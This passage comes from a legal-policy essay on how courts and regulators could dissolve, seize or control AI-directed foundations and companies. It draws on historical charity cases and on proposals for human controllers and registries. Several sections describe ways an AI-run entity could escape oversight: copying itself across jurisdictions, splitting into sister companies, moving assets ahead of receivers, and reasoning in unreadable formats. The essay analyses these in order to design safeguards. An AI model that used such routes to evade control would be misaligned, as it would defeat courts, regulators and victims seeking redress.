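The parties left the judge to decide only how much more Trump owed over the Iowa fundraiser. She found he had breached his duty to the foundation by letting his campaign control the money. The state wanted the full $2.823 million, but she awarded $2 million because the donations had eventually reached veterans' charities. The foundation no longer existed to receive the damages, so they went to the same eight charities, bringing each one's total to about $470,000. She refused to add a penalty of twice the damages because Trump had accepted conditions meant to prevent a repetition. He paid in December 2019, and the settlement also required him to make 19 admissions, according to Axios' *Trump pays charities $2M to resolve foundation funds misuse lawsuit* (2019).

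The foundation's own money stayed in charity. That is good for the public, but it makes dissolution a mild threat to an AI whose goal another charity could pursue equally well. The personal consequences fell on the humans involved. Trump had to pay damages and would need independent directors, expert lawyers and annual audits at any New York charity he helped to run. Three of his children, who had sat on the board, completed training in directors' duties. A court could similarly forbid an AI system to direct another charity, but it would need a way to recognise the same system under a different name.

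The case also went fairly smoothly because the parties settled most of it at the judge's urging. An AI instructed never to settle could have made the state prove every claim at trial.

### A church with perpetual succession

Congress acted more harshly against the Mormon church, whose leaders taught polygamy. In 1862 it banned polygamy in the territories, which were not yet states. It also barred religious and charitable corporations there from holding land worth more than $50,000, and any excess would escheat to the United States. This was in effect an American mortmain law. The church kept buying land, and members held the legal title on "secret trusts", much as feoffees had once held land for English monasteries.

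In February 1887 Congress passed a second Act, which annulled the church's charter, dissolved the corporation and ordered the US attorney general to wind it up. The Act exempted places of worship, clergy houses and burial grounds. While the bill awaited the president's decision, the church's trustee, John Taylor, transferred its money, shares and other movable property to local church corporations. The courts later treated this transfer as void because its purpose was to evade the law. They also cancelled deeds that Taylor and others had signed that summer.

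The government sued on 30 September, and on 7 November the territory's supreme court appointed a receiver, Frank Dyer, to take possession of the church's property and manage it for the court. Dyer took over a farm, coal lands, shares in gas and telegraph companies, 30,158 sheep and $237,666.15 in cash. Church members valued everything he held at about $750,000, excluding the temple block in Salt Lake City. The court valued that block at $500,000 and left it to the worshippers. The government originally claimed that the church owned about $3 million of property. It may have exaggerated, or the church may have moved some of the property before Dyer could take it.

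The church argued that its charter was a contract, which Congress could not break. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in 1890, because the charter had come from a territorial legislature whose acts Congress had kept the power to annul. Some members claimed the property on behalf of more than 100,000 believers. The Court replied that members of a charity, unlike shareholders in a business, have no such claim when it closes. A dissolved charity's movable property passes to the control of the state, "like that of a man dying without heirs".

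But the state could not simply keep the money. The majority held that cy-près also applies when a charity's purpose is illegal, so its funds should go to the closest lawful purpose. They traced the idea to a Roman jurist who was asked about a legacy for games that the law had banned. He advised using the money to preserve the dead man's memory in some lawful way rather than returning it to the heirs.

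Chief Justice Fuller, dissenting, wrote that Congress could punish polygamy but could not confiscate a corporation's property on the ground that people might have committed crimes. He also found the majority's use of charity law illogical, because if the fund's purpose was as wicked as the majority claimed, a court should not look for a similar one. This objection has some force against a fund with a single illegal aim, but it is weaker against a church that also relieved the poor, since a court can keep the lawful purpose.

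In *Mormon Church v. United States* (1891), the U.S. Supreme Court revised the order on the church's movable property. It sent the case back to Utah in November 1893, in *United States v. Mormon Church*, after Congress had passed a resolution returning the money to the church for charitable use. By then the church's president had told members to stop entering plural marriages. The church got its land back in 1896. The seizure therefore worked more like the medieval kings' seizures of town liberties, which usually ended once the town gave way, than like a permanent confiscation.

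A legislature could not safely copy the 1887 Act today. The Act is now considered a violation of the First Amendment's protection of religious freedom, according to *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. An AI-directed foundation with no religious purpose would not have that protection, but it could still invoke the ban on bills of attainder.

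### How often dissolution is a punishment

Lawyers call the destruction of a company through prosecution the "corporate death penalty". Ramirez, in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, discusses it as a way of "containing the machine", meaning the corporation. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud came to light in 2001, prosecutors investigated Andersen for destroying documents. Plea talks failed, and the government charged the firm with one count of obstructing justice, as Brickey (2003) recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. A jury convicted it in 2002.

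Andersen collapsed after its clients left, though no court had ordered it to dissolve. An audit firm depends on its reputation and on permission to audit public companies. BYU Marriott School of Business' *BYU Study* (2022) puts Andersen's partners and staff at 85,000, most of whom had no direct responsibility for the scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, because the jury instructions had misstated the law. O'Connell and Patry discuss the ruling in *Andersen v. U.S.*

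Prosecutors became reluctant to risk another collapse and often made agreements with large companies instead of seeking convictions. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) followed publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 to test whether this fear was justified. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results from an early draft. It reports that 36 of the 51 companies were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff did not attribute any of those failures to the conviction.

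These figures are good evidence that a conviction rarely destroys a large public company, but they do not prove that prosecutors were wrong to worry about the companies they spared. Prosecutors may have avoided charging the most fragile companies, which would then be missing from the sample. Andersen would also have been missing, because it was a partnership. Markoff accepted that some companies are more vulnerable, and suggested that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Samuel Buell, who helped to prosecute Andersen, contrasts it with BP and Siemens, which survived being branded as criminals. In a passage quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, he writes that Andersen was "already gravely wounded" by Enron.

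An endowment is even less likely than a public company to collapse in this way. It has no customers to lose, and the shares and bonds it holds pay the same income after a conviction as before. It might lose future donations, its tax exemption or the services of its bank after a scandal. But if a state wants to end a well-funded endowment, it will usually have to do so deliberately.

### Ending the entity and stopping the software

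In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider whether giving rights to future AI systems would prevent governments from switching them off. They distinguish natural persons, such as humans, from corporate persons, which states create and can dissolve. They argue that the power to dissolve an AI-run corporation is already an off-switch, and that a court would have to balance an AI's rights against human safety only if the law recognised the AI as a natural person.

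A foundation has no right to life, and its AI director would not acquire one by running it. Dissolving the foundation ends its legal existence but does not stop the computers its director runs on.

Alexander and Simon define an off-switch as a reversible pause that preserves an AI's current state and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A kill-switch would destroy the system. Dissolution neither pauses nor destroys the software. A temporary court order suspending a foundation's powers is closer to an off-switch because the court can lift it later, but it also has no effect on a server until somebody carries it out.

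Utah's territorial court found that after 1887 the Mormon church continued as an unincorporated religious body, with substantially the same organisation and teachings. It had lost its corporation and control of most of its property. An AI could also carry on after losing its legal entity, for as long as someone paid for its computing power.

Dissolution would still considerably limit what such an AI could do through ordinary institutions. Banks would have no reason to accept its instructions, and nobody could rely on a contract it signed for a foundation that no longer existed. A court could cancel transfers it made after dissolution, as the Utah courts did with the trustees' deeds. However, dissolution might do little to recover money already spent.

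Alexander and Simon accept that a system that resisted could be hard to switch off in practice, whatever its legal status, but their argument is mainly about whether the law would permit switching it off. They note that states have only "some" discretion in dissolving corporations and must do so according to law. Even the Trump Foundation, which agreed to close, took 18 months from lawsuit to final payment. If an AI were about to cause serious harm, a government would need emergency powers over the computers themselves, which company law does not normally provide.

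### What a receiver would need

A court could appoint a receiver to control both an AI-directed foundation and its software, but the receiver would then need to gain control of the foundation's accounts, digital keys and hosting contracts. Dyer, by contrast, could find named people who held the church's land and a bishop who had its movable property.

Bank and investment accounts should be the easiest property for a receiver to take over, because a bank normally obeys a court in its own country. The receiver would need a list of the accounts and an order requiring each bank to ignore the AI's instructions. Tax returns and past statements should help to identify the accounts.

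Keys are harder to take over. These are the passwords and secret codes that let the AI approve payments, sign documents and change its own computer systems. The receiver has to cancel the old keys and issue new ones, because the AI may still have the originals even after the receiver gets copies. No bank can do this for cryptocurrency, so the receiver must move the money to a new address before the AI moves it somewhere else.

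Who can stop the software depends on how it is hosted. If the foundation rents access to an AI company's model, the supplier can close the account and keep serving the same model to other customers. If the foundation runs its own copy on rented servers, the receiver needs the hosting company to cut the connection and preserve the data. If it owns the machines, somebody has to find the building and take possession of them. In each case the receiver should save the AI's records before shutting it down, since they may be the only full account of what the foundation owned and owed.

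Freezing the bank accounts first could warn the AI and give it time to move other assets, so the receiver would ideally obtain the orders in secret and act on all the accounts and servers at once. But stopping everything could hurt innocent people. If the AI pays the wages at fifty clinics every Friday, the receiver must either take over the payments immediately or keep part of the system running under supervision.

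The receiver's costs normally come out of the property, as they did in Utah, so appointing one might not be worthwhile for a small foundation. Even with a large foundation, the receiver could be unable to take its cryptocurrency if the AI held the only copy of the key. Switching the AI off without recovering the key from its saved data would end the foundation, but the money would be lost to both creditors and charity.

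## Escape by copying, splitting and moving abroad

A court can seize an AI-directed foundation's money and computers only while they are within the court's reach and still belong to the foundation. A medieval abbey could do little to change either condition because its wealth was mostly land. Monastic orders did found new houses, but a new Cistercian house needed an abbot, twelve monks and an estate to feed them. Copying software takes minutes, and a founder can form a company to go with the copy within an hour in some places and for as little as $70 in others.

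LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the source of those last figures, is about legal entities that an algorithm controls without human participation. LoPucki expects them to do best in crime, because no government can imprison them. He also expects philanthropists to create them, and a founder could use one to support a cause so unpopular that inheritance law would not allow it.

### Four weaknesses in company law

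LoPucki identifies four weaknesses: algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of entity, entities can easily change the law that governs them, governments do not know who controls the entities they register, and governments compete to register more.

LoPucki built on Bayern's technique for putting an algorithm in charge of an LLC and tried something similar with a corporation. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that abolished the board and gave management to an LLC, and Delaware registered it. If the clause is valid, a Delaware corporation does not need human directors. But registration is weak evidence that the clause is valid, because a judge could still refuse to uphold it.

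Moving is easy because a company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of the place where it is registered continues to govern it. It can change that law by merging with a foreign company, converting into one, or selling its assets to a new company abroad and then dissolving. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register while it continues to exist at home, which gives it a second nationality to use if its home government turns hostile. LoPucki checked eight places outside the United States and found that six, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, let companies move both in and out by at least one route. China and Japan allowed neither.

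LoPucki's argument about secrecy relies on experiments by J. C. Sharman, who studies shell companies. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 181 countries. Nearly half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman bought a Nevada corporation with a stand-in director and stand-in shareholders. One of the five largest American banks then opened an account for it based on a scanned driving licence with an old address.

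Governments also earn money from registering companies, so each has a reason to impose fewer rules than its rivals. LoPucki concludes that no limit on algorithmic control can work until nearly every government has adopted it. In one of his examples, ten governments each have a 90 per cent chance of banning such entities, so an entity that has copied itself into all ten will have one surviving copy on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an entity in a single country. If the governments follow the same international standard, they will tend to decide alike, and the extra copies will add much less protection.

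LoPucki's conclusion is more convincing about registration than about property. A government that cancels a company's charter cannot stop it from getting another one abroad, but LoPucki accepts that the government can seize any assets and operations that remain on its territory. Most governments have chosen not to regulate companies formed elsewhere, and EU law partly forbids member states from doing so. In the Centros case of 1999, the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch of a British company that would do all its business in Denmark, even if its owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Danish capital rules. A country with a large market could still achieve a lot on its own if the endowment wants something there, such as American shares or a clinic in Berlin.

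A charity's assets are also harder to move than a company's. In New York, a charity needs approval from the attorney general or a court before it disposes of all or nearly all its assets, so it cannot secretly sell everything to a copy of itself in the Cayman Islands and then dissolve. A founder who foresaw this restriction would set up the charity abroad from the start.

### What has changed since 2018

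When LoPucki wrote, Congress had spent nearly ten years considering whether companies should disclose their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. He cited an estimate that gave one version of the bill a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress nevertheless passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021, and companies began reporting to the Treasury in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. The result is roughly what LoPucki expected. *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (Medina, 2026) reports that the reforms politicians promised after that leak of offshore financial records have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

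In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened company ownership registers to everyone, but in November 2025 Britain began requiring company directors, and the people who control companies, to prove their identity. Such a check would not detect an AI directly. LoPucki argues, however, that disclosure would force an AI-run entity either to admit that no human was in control or to falsely name one, and investigators report that people who act as fronts usually confess when questioned.

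Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have widened the choice of charters with their statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites alongside LoPucki's warning. But competition between jurisdictions has not yet removed every rule. Argentina's deregulation minister hoped to attract hundreds of millions of AI agents. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the country's bill would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter, the person who sets up the company, with unlimited liability. Another country could undercut those terms, but Argentina would not have proposed them if it were competing only to deregulate.

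### Thousands of sister companies

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, object to AI personhood in general. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to further rights until humans lost control. They are particularly worried about the machine corporation, or M-corp, a company run only by AI. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel calls it a "massive shortcut", since the AI would inherit the rights companies have already won.

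In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) compares this to a Sybil attack, a security term for one person operating many false identities. Here each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

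Human-run businesses already use related tactics. *Europe sanctioned crypto exchange HTX* (Woodman, 2026) cites experts who said that, after the sanctions, the cryptocurrency exchange was rapidly generating new accounts in a way that could confuse the authorities. AI would mainly make such tactics cheaper. A thousand companies need a thousand sets of financial statements, tax returns and replies to official letters. A human group would need a large staff to produce these, and any employee might talk to the police. Companies run by AI would still leave records, and the payments between them would help show which ones belonged together.

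Proving intent could be harder. The evidence of an M-corp's intent would be in its reasoning logs, the text an AI produces as it works through a problem, and these could run to millions or billions of documents. A lawyer who read 500 a day would need about eight working years to finish the first million, but prosecutors could search the logs with software. Logs that nobody could read would be a bigger problem, and Markovic reports that some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to follow.

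LoPucki and Hoel both point out that American companies may spend money on elections, so AI-run companies could oppose laws meant to restrain them. Splitting adds little to this power, because a thousand companies with $1,000 each have no more to spend than one company with $1 million. But splitting would help hide where the money came from.

Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, which LoPucki considered the decisive problem.

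### Why capital rules fail when companies are cheap

A regulator could require every company to hold enough money to pay for its accidents, instead of trying to identify who controls each one. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has built an economic model of why this requirement may fail. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out the model's main results.

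An invented example shows how splitting works. A foundation sets aside $5 million for 100 self-driving vans that deliver medicine to clinics, and the regulator requires $50,000 of capital for each van. One serious accident causes $5 million of damage.

| Number of companies | Vans in each | Capital in each | Most that one accident can cost the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $5 million | $5 million |
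| 25 | 4 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The foundation obeys the rule and puts up the same total in every row. But splitting reduces the assets a court can reach after an accident, which gives the foundation less reason to be careful. Suppose a yearly brake inspection costs $2,000 a van and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident. If one company owns all the vans, each inspection saves it $5,000 in expected losses (0.001 × $5 million), so inspections are worth paying for. If each company owns four vans, an inspection saves only $200, and an AI that considered only the foundation's money would skip it. Banning one-van companies would not solve this, because Zucca finds that entities with a few units keep most of the protection.

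Shared software creates a different problem because one defect can make all the vans crash together. If the vans fail independently, the chance of more than one accident in a year is just under 0.5 per cent, so a single company's $5 million is nearly always enough. If they all run the same AI model, and a defect makes every van crash once in a thousand years, the average yearly damage is still $500,000, but it comes as $500 million at once, and the foundation's $5 million pays 1 per cent of it. Combining the companies would not help. Ordinary software has already failed this way, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

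Insurance regulators sometimes require enough capital to cover the losses in 99.5 per cent of years. Under that standard, the independent vans would need $5 million and the identical vans would need nothing, because a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster is too rare to count. Zucca warns that such a rule can give almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

The model's developer is often in the best position to find a shared defect, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under present liability rules. He compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans, sells them to investors and then cares less whether the borrowers repay. Regulators require such lenders to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. An AI developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would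 have to bear the full harm its defects caused.

Zucca would also combine the liability of entities under common control, so that a victim of one van could claim against all $5 million. This is a good answer to splitting, but it requires information about who controls each entity, which LoPucki says governments lack. Making developers pay is less useful against a perpetual endowment, which may keep using its own copy of a model long after the developer has closed.

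### What creditors can undo

Courts have dealt for centuries with debtors who hide their property. In Twyne's Case (1602), Pierce owed Twyne £400 and another creditor £200. When the other creditor sued, Pierce secretly gave Twyne all his goods, worth £300. Pierce kept using the goods, and even sheared the sheep and put his own mark on them. The Court of Star Chamber held that the gift was fraudulent.

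The modern rules on fraudulent transfers fit the M-corps' main tactic well. In most American states, a creditor can usually undo a transfer up to four years old if the debtor made it to hinder creditors. A creditor can also undo a transfer by an insolvent debtor that did not receive a fair price, without having to search a billion documents for proof of intent. If an M-corp owed crash victims $4 million and gave its last $3 million to a sister company, the victims could pursue the money there, and through later transfers until it reached somebody who had paid a fair price in good faith.

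The difficulty is that software can move the money again while lawyers are still drafting their claim against the last company to hold it. The rules also do little against the foundation in the example, which divided its vans among 100 companies before anyone was hurt.

If an M-corp sells its business to a sister company at a fair price, creditors can sue the sister company under the doctrine of successor liability. A buyer doesn't normally take on the seller's debts, but courts make exceptions when the sale is really a merger, when the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or when the purpose is to escape the debts. LoPucki cites a 2016 New York federal case that treated transfers of assets as a merger. To decide whether one company continues another, courts look mainly at whether the owners, directors and managers are the same. An M-corp may have no humans in these positions, so a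 judge would have to treat the AI as its manager, which seems a fairly small step.

Splitting a business in advance is harder to undo. In 1962 a New York cab ran over John Walkovszky. The company that owned the cab had two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance, and its shareholder, Carlton, allegedly had nine more companies like it. Walkovszky asked the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means making an owner pay a company's debts. In 1966 New York's highest court refused on the facts he had alleged, because it was not enough that the company had too little money. But the judges said the whole business could be liable if the ten companies were really one business.

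Treating sister companies as one business would be more useful against AI-directed bodies than ordinary veil-piercing, because a foundation or a memberless LLC has no owner to hold liable. LoPucki thinks copies of an algorithm could resist this treatment better than humans can, since a court has a reason to disregard the separate existence of several companies when one person is in charge of them all. That seems doubtful, because a judge has much the same reason if one AI controls the bank accounts of twenty companies and moves money freely among them. But running the same model should not be enough alone, because thousands of unrelated businesses may rent it from one supplier.

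Registering abroad could give the founder more protection. LoPucki notes that in many EU countries, the law of the place where a company is registered determines whether claimants can pierce the veil. The founder can therefore choose which law future victims will have to use.

### Freezing accounts and cutting off services

A freezing order can overcome the difference in speed because it stops the money from moving before the court decides who should get it. English judges can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide before trial. The US Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal judges generally cannot do this in an ordinary claim for damages, though they have wider powers in some other cases, including many that the government brings. The order works because banks and brokers obey it, so a company's Marshall Islands charter does not protect its account in New York.

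Banks may also ask for information that registries do not. A US Treasury rule that took effect in May 2018 made banks identify a human who controls each company or non-profit corporation that opens an account. An M-corp could pay somebody to be that person, but investigators would then have someone to question.

Shipping shows how much a government can achieve by pressuring service providers. Owners of tankers that carry Iranian oil have repeatedly re-registered them in different countries, much as M-corps might change charters. OFAC's *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes a network that kept issuing the flags of Dominica, Guyana and other countries after they withdrew its authority to register ships. OFAC warns insurers, banks and others that they risk penalties if they serve such ships. One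 powerful government can therefore act against ships from any registry, but the alert also shows that owners have continued to evade sanctions and increasingly rely on false flags.

An M-corp would depend on its suppliers even more than a tanker does, because it needs computing power every minute. If thousands of sister companies rented the same model from one supplier, their failures would be simultaneous, but a single order to that supplier could also stop them all. The order would not stop companies that run their own copies of the model in countries that ignore it.

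### The Ooki DAO judgment

American courts have already dealt with organisations that tried to use software to escape the law. A company called bZeroX ran a blockchain trading platform. In August 2021 its founders transferred control of the platform to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on its decisions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that one aim of the transfer was to make the platform "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 it sued the DAO for offering illegal trading and failing to check customers' identities.

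The DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the lawsuit, so the agency served it through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge allowed this. After outside groups objected, he told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 the judge held that Ooki DAO was a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to close its website.

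The Ooki DAO judgment shows that a group can be sued even if it has no charter, board or address. That should also help claimants against an AI-directed body, because they could serve it through whatever channel it uses to talk to customers. But the court did not decide what happens when a group has no human members. It treated the DAO as an association of its token holders, and the founders were known people who had separately agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty. If AI systems held every token, there might be no association of persons to sue. The ruling is also a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side at trial or on appeal.

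Claimants can find a defendant more easily when a body is registered. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) distinguishes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold assets, from a registered DAO, which has its own property and which claimants can sue. An AI-directed foundation is like the registered DAO in this respect.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody owned

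Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace a payment. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned it and said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The service consisted largely of smart contracts, and in 2020 its developers had permanently given up the power to change or stop the ones that held users' money.

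Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The sanctions statute let OFAC block property in which a foreign person had an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. They also observed that anyone with an internet connection could still use the contracts despite the sanctions, and left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

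The ruling would protect very little of what an AI-directed foundation has. The foundation's bank balance, shares and servers are property, and so is an AI model that its owner can retrain, sell or delete. The judges were interpreting one sanctions statute and did not hold that autonomous software in general is beyond the law. A large AI model also needs specialised machines that somebody owns and pays for, and a court can order that person to turn them off, whereas a smart contract is a small program that runs on the computers of everyone who maintains the blockchain.

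The hardest case would be an endowment that kept its money in an unchangeable contract while its AI ran elsewhere. A government could shut down the AI and still be unable to take the money, but it could prosecute people who had helped to set up the arrangement. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. If an endowment had already run for a century, however, its developers would be dead and could not be prosecuted.

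## Proposed safeguards: a responsible human, registration, capital and a fixed term

Prosecuting an endowment's developers works only while they are alive, so most of the proposed safeguards try to keep another living person, or at least some money, within a court's reach for as long as the endowment lasts. These safeguards address penalties better than succession.

### A human who can stop the software

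Hoel and Aguirre recommend "natural-person control" over AI systems. As Markovic describes the rule, a jurisdiction would let a company register or do business there only if a person the authorities could identify actually controlled the company and answered for its conduct. The rule would therefore apply to a Marshall Islands company doing business in New York.

A human with real control would help with all three tests. Prosecutors would have someone to imprison, a successor would take over when that person died or resigned, and the controller could propose dissolution even if the AI never would.

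Proving control is harder than requiring it, because a job title is weak evidence of it. A regulator could test control by arriving unannounced and asking the controller to stop a payment and then suspend the AI. The controller should be able to do both alone, with keys that the AI cannot cancel and without breaching the founding documents. This test would show that the controller has the power to intervene, but not that they understand the endowment well enough to know when to use it. Records of past decisions would help the regulator judge that, since a controller who has approved 40,000 grants and refused none is probably not reading them.

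*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a collection of control rules from many fields, cites the EU requirement that at least two people effectively direct a bank, and the principle that a machine should stop when its human operator lets go of the controls. For an endowment, this principle could mean that the AI's power to spend expires every 90 days unless a human renews it. The controller's death would then stop payments within three months instead of leaving the AI in sole charge. The endowment would also need a second controller, because one person's illness could otherwise leave the staff of fifty clinics unpaid.

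Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The accountable human must be able to run something, whereas the stand-in for a French abbey only had to die, but both are cheap to hire if nobody checks what they do. Someone who took $1,000 a year from each of 500 companies would earn $500,000 and have about four working hours a year for each.

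Limiting the number of posts one person can hold would make figureheads more expensive. With a limit of ten, a figurehead would have to charge each company $50,000 to earn $500,000. A rich endowment could easily pay that, so the limit would work mainly against large groups of cheap shell companies. Personal liability is a limited safeguard because a figurehead may own almost nothing. The threat of prison is stronger, but some people would still accept the risk for enough money.

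Even a human controller with real power has a drawback for the founder, who may have chosen an AI to avoid human self-interest. The Trump Foundation's trouble arose because a human had complete control of it.

### Credentials that lapse

A registry could make an AI's power to act depend on its link to somebody responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* sets out one such design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an operator registers each AI agent and links it to one or more identified legal persons. The agent also carries legal rules in a form that software can apply, and a program checks each act against them as it happens. If the agent loses its link to the person behind it, its credential lapses, and organisations that admit only registered agents turn it away.

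If an endowment's AI tries to transfer $2 million, the bank's system checks whether the AI's credential is still valid, whom the AI acts for and whether it has authority to pay that much. If the credential has lapsed, the bank refuses the payment. The AI can keep running on its own server, but it can no longer spend the money in that account. This is much faster than having a receiver serve a separate order on every bank.

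The design has a serious gap for endowments, because a foundation is itself a legal person. If the register links the AI to the foundation it directs, the link may never break. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal is better here because its national registry would tie each agent to a human supervisor through an identifier like a licence plate. If the identifier lapsed when the supervisor died, the endowment would have to find a replacement and apply to the registrar, who could inspect the endowment or charge a fee. Arbel and colleagues' register for A-corps relies on human owners, whom a foundation does not have.

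Letting a credential lapse restricts an AI only when others check it, so an AI looking for a bank needs to find only one that doesn't check. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework among its limits, and warns that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability.

It also leaves open who should govern the registry, which matters because the operator could cut off a lawful charity instantly. Charles II needed nearly two years and a court case to take London's charter, whereas a registry could do similar damage by mistake. A right to a quick hearing, with essential payments allowed to continue in the meantime, would reduce this risk.

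### Humans above, the AI below

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes another approach for limited companies in the European Union. A human controls a holding company, which owns and directs an operating company. An AI handles the operating company's daily business, but the holding company can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down.

The operating company's articles require it to publish a report every quarter and have an outside audit every year, and prohibit it from developing weapons. Crimes, security breaches and unexplained departures from its purpose immediately suspend the AI's autonomy, and the holding company takes over. Less urgent problems, such as a lasting shortage of revenue or several well-founded complaints, lead to a review. If the operating company closes, its remaining assets go to the purposes in its articles. Brensing is developing a pilot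 in Cyprus, where one company can be the director of another.

The power to suspend the AI is the most useful part of this design, because dissolving a company does not stop the software that runs it. The human controller can stop the AI first and decide later whether to close the company.

Brensing describes the holding company as bearing ultimate liability, but this liability is less secure because a company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Brensing answers that courts can pierce the corporate veil when people use a structure to avoid their obligations, but relying on this would leave many victims with a difficult lawsuit. A written guarantee from the holding company would be simpler, though worth only as much as the holding company's assets.

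Brensing's aims are also in tension. The framework treats an arbitrary shutdown as human misuse and tries to deter it through damage to the controller's reputation and possible legal action. This could make the controller hesitate in a doubtful case, when the power to shut down the AI is most valuable. The company would also spend half of its net profits on research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities, so a successful company could end up paying for campaigns to loosen the controls on itself.

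The structure has to change for an endowment, since nobody can own a foundation. A foundation with a human board could hold the fund and own an AI-run company that makes the grants. If the fund is worth $100 million and the board releases 5 per cent a year, the AI controls $5 million at a time instead of the whole fund. The board can replace the AI or close the company without going to court, and new members replace those who retire or die. The founder gives up the AI's exclusive control but keeps most of the benefits of AI management.

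### Capital, insurance and developers

Money set aside for victims helps with penalties but not with succession. *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* suggests that lawmakers might require autonomous entities to be open to lawsuits and able to buy insurance, while giving them no other rights. That could suit a delivery robot, but an endowment needs at least the right to own its fund.

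A minimum capital rule would barely affect a large endowment. If a $1 billion endowment had to keep $5 million in cash, and cash earned three percentage points less than its other investments, the rule would cost it $150,000 a year. A food bank with $200,000 could not comply. The minimum should therefore depend on both a body's size and the harm it could do.

Capital rules also fail when a founder can divide the risky work among many companies, as Zucca's model shows. Compulsory insurance can do better. In the earlier example of medicine vans, a $2,000 brake inspection removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 million accident. If each van belongs to a separate company with $50,000, the inspection saves that company only $50 in expected losses. If the law required $5 million of insurance for each van, an insurer would have to charge about $5,000 a year for an uninspected van and very little for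 an inspected one. The inspection would then be worth paying for however the foundation divided the vans.

This works only if the insurer can tell which vans are safe, and an AI's judgment is much harder to check than a van's brakes. If one software defect made all the vans crash, the insurer might be unable to pay the $500 million of claims. Liability insurance also usually excludes deliberate harm. Delaware's draft presumes that an AI agent intends the results a prudent person would foresee, and an insurer might cite that presumption to avoid paying. A legislature that adopted both rules would need to expressly prohibit insurers from doing so.

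*Who Can Say No?* notes that under banking law, a bank publishes its capital ratio, an outsider checks it, and the supervisor intervenes when it falls below a fixed level. A supervisor of AI-directed bodies could similarly restrict a body's payments while it still had money. Delaware's draft makes inadequate capital a ground for dissolution, which may come too late for anyone the company has already harmed.

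Developers could pay for harm that the endowment cannot cover. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, opposes AI personhood partly because a firm could leave its riskiest decisions to an AI entity and let the entity fail. Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, favours the present position, which treats AI systems as tools and holds the companies that create them responsible. That description overstates how easily victims can recover money, since they often have to prove carelessness. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and increase the liability of developers whose agents reason in ways people cannot read. Both ideas are sensible, but they work only while the developer is still in business.

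### Charters that expire

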